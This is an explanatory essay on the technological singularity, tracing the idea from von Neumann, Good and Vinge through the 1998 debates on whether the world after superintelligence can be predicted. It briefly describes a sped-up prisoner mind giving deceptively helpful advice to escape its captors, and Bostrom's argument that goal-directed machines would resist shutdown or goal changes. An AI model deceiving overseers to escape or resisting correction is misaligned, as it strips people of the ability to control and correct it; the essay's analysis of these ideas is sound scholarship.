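# Life after the singularity: uploaded minds, merged networks, machine-made plenty and the limits of prediction

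## What the singularity is and who proposed it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress. Such a mind might be a computer program, a person altered by technology, or a network of people and machines that thinks as one. Many writers expect a superintelligence to follow, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Until now people have done all the inventing. Proponents of the idea argue that if that stopped being true, the world could change faster, or more strangely, than it ever has.

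### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann had helped to found game theory and modern computing. After he died in 1957, Ulam wrote a memorial, *John von Neumann* (1958), in which he recalled their discussing the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in any form the two men knew.

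Ulam's whole account of the remark is that one sentence. He put no quotation marks around it, so the phrase may be his own. He did not mention thinking machines, and in the sentence just before it, von Neumann worries that people might lose interest in science. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function neither approaches a single value nor goes to infinity. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

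The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, began his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its own designers and could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last thing people ever needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the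 date doesn't affect his argument, which depends on how much better each new machine is than the last and how long each round of design takes. Good's short statement of the argument specifies neither.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, turned these remarks into a named theory. His list of his essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published attempt at the subject. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularizing the term.

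Later writers usually cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted his predecessors, von Neumann and Good, but thought neither had gone far enough. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Good had foreseen the runaway growth of machine intelligence, but not the disturbing consequence that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

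Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the term "singularity" with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Physicists have generally taken a singularity as a sign of a problem with the theory. The Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of an early model of the atom, which contained singularities that nobody believed in. Over a few decades, quantum theory supplied a more accurate description without them. On that reading, a technological singularity is primarily a point where forecasters' models stop working, which leaves open what happens in the world itself.

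### Vinge's four routes

Vinge saw several ways in which a greater mind might come about:

- Researchers build a computer that is "awake" and equals a human being in intelligence, and soon afterwards a better one.
- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users. Vinge had the young internet in mind. He suspected that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a discussion network where administrators helped one another.
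- The interface between person and computer becomes so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He put "awake" in quotation marks. His argument depends on what the machine can do, regardless of whether it experiences anything.

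He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability with tools, networks or implants rather than building a separate artificial mind. By 2005 he also included biology. Much of this work goes on without anyone thinking of it as a route to superhuman minds. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposals included letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments and developing brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals into it. He thought amplification was very likely much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems already have a solution in human beings.

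Brain emulation, which the list leaves out, has since become as familiar as any route on it. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, closely enough to behave as that brain would. An upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain. People could make one without a theory of intelligence if they could copy a working brain well enough.

An upload that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain would have what Vinge called weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind at a higher speed. He called a qualitatively better mind strongly superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of thought. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence describes the weak kind. This is understandable, since novelists can still write about a fast human.

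### What people mean by the word

By the late 1990s people who argued about the singularity were often arguing about different things. The economist Robin Hanson tried to force some order on the debate in 1998. He invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, as Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records, and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment, "Singularity and Predictability", Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes at length. Bostrom separated three claims:

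- Verticality: at some point technological progress becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of it would look nearly vertical.
- Superintelligence: someone creates minds far better than human ones.
- Unpredictability: people who live before that point cannot know what the world after it will be like. (This is the unpredictability thesis.)

Any of these could hold without the other two. A town in 2100 would have verticality alone if its engineers were no cleverer than today's but had workshops that turned any drawing into a finished object overnight. New products would appear faster than ever before, but the town would stay fairly predictable because people would still want familiar things. If the town instead had no such workshops but had a superintelligence so slow and expensive to run that it answered one question a year, on a subject its owners chose, life would continue at its old pace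 and along expected lines. Even with neither the workshops nor the superintelligence, a close election or a mutation in one virus could still change the town in ways that nobody in 2026 could have foreseen.

Vinge did not give the three equal weight. In his reply to the commentators, he treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His own position was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that progress in a world that contains it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. This second point is much milder than Bostrom's unpredictability, since something can be harder to understand without being unknowable. Vinge still felt drawn to the stronger version but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He also conceded that the word "singularity" misleads people into thinking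 that something becomes infinite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, classified ideas about the singularity slightly differently. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. |
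| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make a future far weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart can tell what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

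The core claims support one another, but the strong claims are incompatible. Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. The event-horizon school must object that nobody can predict anything that far ahead. The explosion school must object that the curve is too slow, since minds that run at the speed of transistors will by then be doing the research. So anyone who predicts a date for the singularity, a runaway increase in intelligence after it and a future that nobody can foresee is combining three theories that cannot all be true in their strong forms.

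Vinge was also less certain by 1998 than the table suggests. Ulam had used the word in print 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* piece, although Yudkowsky says Vinge coined it. Vinge added the link to superhuman minds.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The main groupings were the familiar three, which he traced in *An overview of models of technological singularity* to Bostrom's 1998 comment. Some of the others have little to do with intelligence. One is the point halfway up an S-shaped curve where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Another is a crisis that arrives once the world's systems have become too complex and interconnected to stay stable. A third is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the evolution of multicellular life. The ninth meaning, infinite progress in a finite time,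 has almost no defenders, but it has done the most harm to the idea's reputation because critics who take the word literally can dismiss the whole subject as bad physics.

Some writers have narrowed the meaning of "singularity", and others have dropped the word. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the later discussion, it mainly means an intelligence explosion. Bostrom told readers at the start of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it was not about the "miscellaneous notions" that go under the name of the singularity. His caution was reasonable, but the basic definition, that minds greater than human begin to drive progress, is still useful because it leaves open how fast that progress would be and whether anyone could predict it.

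### How fast, and how far along

The passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence is called takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one years or decades. Writers define its starting point differently. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, follows him in measuring from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. Vinge, in his 2005 talk, spoke more loosely of the transition through the singularity. His soft version takes years, and people might disagree even afterwards about when it began and ended. His hard version might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, like an avalanche or an earthquake.

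In a soft takeoff, people can watch, argue and correct mistakes, and Vinge saw many reasons for hope. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. In 1998 he had thought the fast version more plausible but hoped for the slow one. Apart from speed, Sandberg asks whether the takeoff would be local, with one system or small group pulling away from everyone else, or global, with the whole economy moving together.

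Of Vinge's four routes, the first has gone furthest, although he had expected amplification to be easier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Models of the same generation still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions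 that people find simple, and the best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

Such machines exceed nearly everyone at some tasks and fall short of ordinary people at others, a mixture that doesn't fit Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A mathematician who works with one is also a reasonable example of what Vinge meant by amplification, so his two routes may develop together. If either leads to minds that exceed ours at everything, can anyone who lives before that point predict the world after it, and what might that world be like?

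## The view that the world beyond it cannot be foreseen

Vinge's best-known answer was that nobody can predict what the world will be like after the singularity. In 1995 he told Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Kelly later put the interview on his website as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010). Vinge had better arguments than this slogan suggests. He withdrew part of the claim three years after the interview but kept using the old wording in later ones.

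### Why progress would become strange

The argument in his 1993 paper has three steps:

1. Progress comes from minds, and its speed and character depend on what those minds can do.
2. A mind that is better than ours in kind will make progress of a kind that we cannot follow.
3. Our models of the future describe progress that human minds make, so they fail once greater minds take over.

Vinge supported the claim about minds and progress by pointing to evolution. Natural selection tests an adaptation in the world itself, by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such tests even faster would take us as far from the human past as we are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next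 century.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, remarked that most thoughtful people already accept that a billion more years of technological progress could make our descendants' world very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical step was to fit this change into a few years. Hanson also doubted that faster processors mean faster progress, since human progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. That is a good objection to Vinge's timetable, but a weaker one to the claim that we cannot foresee the world after the singularity, because a world beyond our understanding would be just as hard to foresee whether it came in ten years or a billion.

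The rest of the argument depends on the difference between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human mind that runs much faster. Vinge illustrated this with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors and can reach them only through a limited data link. In one week of the captors' time, he would have about 19,000 years to think up advice that sounded helpful but would also set him free. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

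In Vinge's example, speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight, though he added that cleverly rewiring the mind first might change the result. Likewise, if a future mind were as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, more time would not help us follow it. He liked to make the same point by saying that someone could explain the twenty-first century to a visitor from the past such as Mark Twain in a day or two, but not to a goldfish.

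The argument is weakest in its inference from dogs to people. The example shows that some minds have limits that no amount of time removes, but it doesn't show that human minds have them. Unlike dogs, people have writing and mathematics, and over generations they build up ideas that no single person could have reached. There may be a threshold above which any mind can understand a greater one in outline, if slowly. Hanson held roughly this view, and Vinge had only an intuition against it.

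*Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from an online discussion in July 1998, explains that the strong claim requires more than greater minds being very hard to understand. The important concepts would have to be ones that minds like ours cannot grasp at all, so that any analysis we attempted would miss what mattered. Nobody has shown that such concepts exist, and it is hard to see how a human could, since no human could give an example.

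### Selves that copy and merge

Another of Vinge's arguments depends less on how clever the new minds are. In *Vinge on The Singularity* (1993), a version of the same paper, he expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths (the amount of information a channel carries per second), some far higher than speech or writing allows. Such minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

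Human ideas about motive and morality assume that minds do not split or merge. If a mind borrows money, splits into forty copies, and thirty of them then merge with the lender, it is unclear who owes what to whom. Words such as "debtor", "revenge" and "self-interest" presuppose a particular individual who stays roughly the same from day to day. Economists would have trouble too, because most economic models start with a list of the parties and what each of them wants.

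Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which is based on isolated, unchanging minds with thin connections between them. He thought the picture matched our happiest dreams in some ways but also looked a lot like his own worst case, in which minds of human ability, some so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital, serve as parts of larger ones. He still thought there would be ethics, perhaps including rules for telling self from other by the bandwidth of the connection. He also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people would treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them.

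This seems a stronger argument than the one about the dog. A forecaster can often predict what a company or an army will achieve without understanding its plans, if he knows who the players are and what they want. If minds merged and divided freely, he might not know either of those things.

But the argument itself starts from a forecast that the later world will contain very fast networks and minds that can copy themselves. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can know that it will contain these things. Vinge partly recognized this problem in his 1998 replies, where he admitted, with an apology, that several of his points against understanding superhumans depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like.

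### The opaque wall

Vinge also offered evidence from writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI, quotes his recollection that he never wrote the sequel he considered important to his early story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

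By 1993 he thought that other writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right, had run into the same problem. More and more of them felt an "opaque wall" across the future. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to the time after human beings. He expected the problem to spread to other arts, and had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could produce anything people can see.

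This is weak evidence about the future. Vinge reported what his colleagues felt and gave no numbers. A novelist also has to imagine far more than a forecaster does, because he must write out his characters' thoughts, and only a superhuman author could do that convincingly for a superhuman. A forecaster can consider whether such minds will use more energy than we do without doing this.

Vinge himself went on writing by inventing a galaxy divided into zones. In the "Slow Zone", technology levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge described the setting as a playing field where he could try out different possibilities.

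### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge's earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators Hanson gathered in 1998 mainly attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge then softened his claim, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

Vinge even sketched a superhuman that people could partly understand. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but a vast number of unconscious processes would gather and compare information, so it would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. He found this fairly easy to imagine, since self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind too.

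The debate then moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about Vinge's ideas for two weeks. Vinge wrote that his claim left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". He liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson, who had hoped to focus the discussion on a definite theory, gave up at this point and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This was a little harsh, but "less understandable" is vague without some measure of how much less. Physicists predict very well with quantum mechanics, even though it is less understandable than the steam engine.

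Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought "horizon" a better picture. As people became more intelligent they would see further, so the singularity would recede ahead of them and nobody would ever reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way, but he kept his own word for two reasons:

- The human mind was flexible enough to cope with past changes in technology. This change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human being.
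- A horizon suggests a traveller who stays the same person on the way. Vinge thought of a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. The child includes everything that the embryo was, yet it seems wrong to say that the embryo has merely moved on towards its horizon.

He granted "horizon" one advantage, which is that it implies that the change goes on.

Vinge later dropped the milder wording, though he had never stopped believing the strong claim. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In a 2008 interview with David Orban, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more firmly than most people that we can't see past the event horizon.

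### Ranking the scenarios

During the same discussion Vinge listed what he would bet on, from the most to the least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff, with the intelligence spread finely over a distributed system.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually come to form something like a single organism.

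For the scenario without a singularity, Vinge made up "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware improved from a million units to a trillion, the logarithm would rise from 6 to 12, so software on a machine a million times better could be at most twice as effective.

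He used the law to work out what to watch for, without claiming that it was true. If programmers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint, and if they turned to unpredictable, biological ones, he would expect a singularity. Programmers have since moved a long way in the biological direction. The strongest AI systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour developers train rather than write out line by line.

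Vinge can rank scenarios and still call the future unknowable, because his list ranks ways of reaching the singularity or missing it and includes almost nothing about life afterwards. Some of his other remarks are harder to reconcile with that view. In 1993 he wrote that our best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. In the *Wired* interview he suggested that the singularity might explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. The explanation works only if minds beyond the singularity tend to do things that we don't notice, which is a claim about how they behave. He also found it plausible that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they left behind.

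The strong claim would be useless in practice as well. Vinge compared humanity to someone who is about to set off an avalanche and can still affect how it starts. Bostrom pointed out that if the world after the singularity were completely unknowable, no way of starting the singularity would look better than any other. Vinge wrote in 1998 that if takeoff is soft, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if such speculation does better than chance.

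### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Even a mind that nobody understands may have effects that people can foresee. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 discussion, had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet its passengers know roughly where it will land.

Arbital makes the point more exactly with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not predict them. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat most people.

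Arbital then introduces a second player, RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an opponent who can't tell which it will choose gives each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same odds. The opponent's forecast of the next move is always the same for both players, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue should worry him, because he has probably missed its purpose, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. He can therefore predict something about the game's outcome that isn't in his forecasts of single moves.

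Chess is an easy case for prediction, though. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it in, and the rules of the game are fixed. Nobody has a complete list of what is possible in the physical world, and a greater mind might find options that human science has not discovered.

Arbital replies that people can recognise good design without knowing its purpose. Someone who found a huge alien machine could tell that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. Finney noted on the mailing list that even lice and roaches get along well around people. These replies answer the argument from the dog, but they work less well against the argument from merging selves, because RandomBlue and Deep Blue are at least two separate players.

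### Popper's argument without superintelligence

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), using an argument that does not depend on minds greater than ours. He argued against historicism, meaning theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or patterns. McDonough (2021) sets out his reasoning in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the future course of history, there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

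McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day. He couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge. Popper thought it obvious that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his book, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that his argument was not a proof. He later published a formal proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

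If Popper was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either. Every generation and every kind of mind would face a limit to prediction that moved forward as they did, much like Lorrey's horizon. But Popper's argument concerns what people can predict, while Vinge's concerns what they could understand even if someone explained it to them. Mark Twain could not have predicted the transistor, but he could have understood an explanation of it after its invention. Vinge's goldfish would understand no more after the event than before it.

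Popper's reasoning also counts against Vinge's 1993 forecast, which rested largely on a trend, the improvement of computer hardware. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper held that trends cannot support predictions as laws can, because a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. On Popper's view, Vinge had no scientific basis for predicting the singularity, let alone for describing what lay beyond it.

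Popper probably claimed too much. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that his key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody can know it now, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the future, but because they have so often done so before, not because logic requires it. People can also predict an invention in outline long before they know the details. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

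Popper ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge. He allowed conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. For example, if many minds compete for a limited supply of energy, the ones that waste it will tend to lose ground. We can predict this without knowing what those minds will invent, and several of Vinge's critics based their forecasts on similar reasoning.

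## The view that parts of it can be foreseen

Popper left room for conditional forecasts, and several of the people who answered Hanson's invitation in 1998 tried to supply some.

### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge's remark about the goldfish puts all minds on one scale, where each can understand those below it but not those far above it. Hanson, in his comment on Vinge, argued that understanding depends instead on whether a mind can handle abstract descriptions at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems, which can express or compute only a narrow range of things, and general ones, which can eventually cover a huge range. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't follow a description of anything, including another goldfish. People can follow such descriptions, and Hanson thought some very stupid computer programs of 1998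 could too, if someone explained things to them in enough detail.

He granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts we don't have yet, but he saw little reason to think they would be impossible to explain to us. Researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. What one person can grasp also doesn't limit humanity, since groups already manage systems too complex for any one member.

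General ability can still be very slow. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but a billion steps at one a second would take her about 32 years without a break, and she might still have no idea why the answer came out as it did. So Hanson's argument shows that people could in principle receive a description of a greater mind, but the description may be far too long to use. Whether people could understand such minds in practice depends largely on whether the minds can be summarized briefly, as an economy can. A shopkeeper can use a single inflation figure without tracking every purchase in the country.

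Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than stop at a wall. Large features of the future could still be foreseen through such a fog. Early in the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, and turned to how soon and how fast the change would come.

Finney argued that we might draw simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He was responding to the common claim that a superhuman would be to us as we are to an insect, and that we would therefore understand nothing about it. Insects probably don't understand anything, he replied, so the fair test is whether the model of the world built into their instincts predicts people in the insect's own terms. It does so fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals,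 including humans, and some of the humans it meets do try to catch it.

The butterfly has an advantage over us, because natural selection fitted its instincts to large animals over a very long time, whereas nobody has yet met a superhuman mind. Its model also covers very little, and it omits the kind of event people would want to foresee. It includes nothing about the builder who is going to pave the meadow, and the paving will decide whether any butterflies live there next summer.

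### What total ignorance would mean

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that calling the future predictable means that we don't give every possible future the same probability. "Unpredictable" can hardly mean "uncertain", since most forecasts are uncertain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, a forecaster only has to find some futures more likely than others, or rule a few out.

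Another commentator, Mitchell Porter, mocked the alternative. He told Finney and colleagues that he had listed various possibilities and flipped a coin to discover what would happen at the singularity. One of his findings was that a superintelligence really would be incomprehensible to humans.

But equal odds are harder to assign than Nielsen's test implies, because they depend on how the possible futures are divided. If the futures are "people survive" and "people die out", each gets one half. Splitting survival into "in comfort" and "in poverty" lowers the chance of extinction to a third, although nobody has learned anything. A defender of Vinge could argue that the correct list may include possibilities nobody has thought of, in which case putting odds on our own list would not help much.

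Bostrom objects that total ignorance would leave us no reason to try to steer the outcome. That would make the unpredictability thesis inconvenient, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is false. Nor does the thesis remove every reason to act, since someone content with the present could sensibly try to delay the singularity. Bostrom's argument does establish that anyone who works to make the singularity go well has already given up the strong version of the thesis.

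### Limits that no mind can pass

The safest forecasts are about things nobody will ever do. Nielsen's first example was the speed of light. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to reject it.

This is enough to forecast that if a civilisation spreads to other stars, its colonies will have to make most of their decisions separately, however clever they are. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so anyone who sends a question there must wait more than eight years for the answer. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, the wait would feel like more than eight million years. Even Vinge's merging selves could not merge freely over such distances.

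Physicists can sometimes find new limits on technology without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers used elementary facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states.

Some limits come from mathematics alone. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of a computer circuit from a much shorter description of it. A description a few pages long can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve every case efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. This result is firmer than a law of physics because no experiment could overturn it.

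Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. He was more guarded with the physicist Gregory Benford, telling him that some of the barriers we regard as immutable may just be our own misconceptions.

These limits leave almost everything open. Nielsen admitted that the constraints he could prove were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

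### Many minds in competition

Economists can say something about institutions if many independent agents compete. Bostrom thought that some of the agents' behaviour would then follow from economic rationality. Finney suggested that people might still be able to draw simple conclusions like those Hanson drew from selection and evolution.

Suppose two kinds of mind start in equal numbers. The first spends everything it earns on copying itself and doubles in number every year. The second spends much of its income on music and doubles every two years. After twenty years the first kind has grown about a millionfold and the second about a thousandfold, so 99.9 percent of all minds are of the first kind. A forecaster can work this out without knowing what either kind thinks about, but must assume that copies resemble their originals, that both kinds have room to grow, and that nobody intervenes.

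Those assumptions could easily fail. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be many competing agents. Vinge challenged the idea on other grounds in a short 1996 essay attached to his replies. He thought our picture of competition comes from animals, among which the loser dies without offspring. But bacteria exchange genetic material across very different types, so losers often contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its people can take what they know elsewhere. Vinge imagined a network of billions of minds that join to solve a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls". The music lovers might then survive as parts of the copiers. The arithmetic would still apply to whatever gets copied, but that might be a habit or a piece of a mind, and the forecaster would have to know which.

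Damien Sullivan thought that an economist might hardly notice if human beings dissolved into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while national output rose only modestly. Western companies already merge, dissolve and recombine, he told the mailing list, and they make things that no single mind could grasp. This defence of economic forecasting is slightly worrying, because a correct forecast could leave out the end of human beings.

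### The goals of whoever holds power

If one power wins the contest, or there never is one, a forecaster can ask what the winner wants. Bostrom based his most ambitious forecast of 1998 on this question. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they will be in a position to influence its values.
2. It will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit those values.
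3. So someone who knows what its creators value can tell roughly where the world is heading.

Each plausible value has an "attractor", meaning the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that the future contains tracks, each leading to one of these attractors, and that once events are on a track they will follow it to the end.

If the creators valued only pleasure, matter throughout the space they colonised would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, end up in whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure. A forecaster who knew this might still be unable to work out what the arrangement is, and would have no idea how such pleasure feels. Bostrom accepted that superhumans' experiences could be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to goldfish, but he thought we could still predict much of what they did.

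The argument is weakest where it infers a superintelligence's values from those of its creators. Bostrom assumed that the two would match unless someone made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that turned as much of the universe as possible into park benches, except that nobody would want to build one. But if serious mistakes are likely, the list of tracks has to include everything somebody might build by accident, and becomes too long to be very useful.

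His later work avoids this problem by assuming less. In *Superintelligence* he argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make park benches and one whose goal is to prove theorems both need energy, materials and better technology. Neither can finish its work if someone switches it off or rewrites its goals, so both have a reason to prevent this. Arbital adds that we may therefore be more confident about a mind's strategies than about its goals.

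These shared goals are only tendencies. A machine whose goal is to make exactly one park bench may have little use for more resources, and one whose final goal is to be switched off will not resist being switched off. Self-preservation is harder to apply to the merging selves Vinge describes, because it assumes there is a self to preserve. Bostrom's partial answer is that a mind that can easily copy itself need not care much about any particular copy, but would still have a reason to preserve its goals. That answer applies to merged minds only if their goals survive the merger.

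In 1998, Bostrom was already fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's explanation of Fermi's paradox. Vinge seems to have had doubts too, since he told the novelist David Brin that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity.

### Knowing who wins but not how

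Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win games even though they couldn't predict its moves. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* explains that as a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but surer of the final result.

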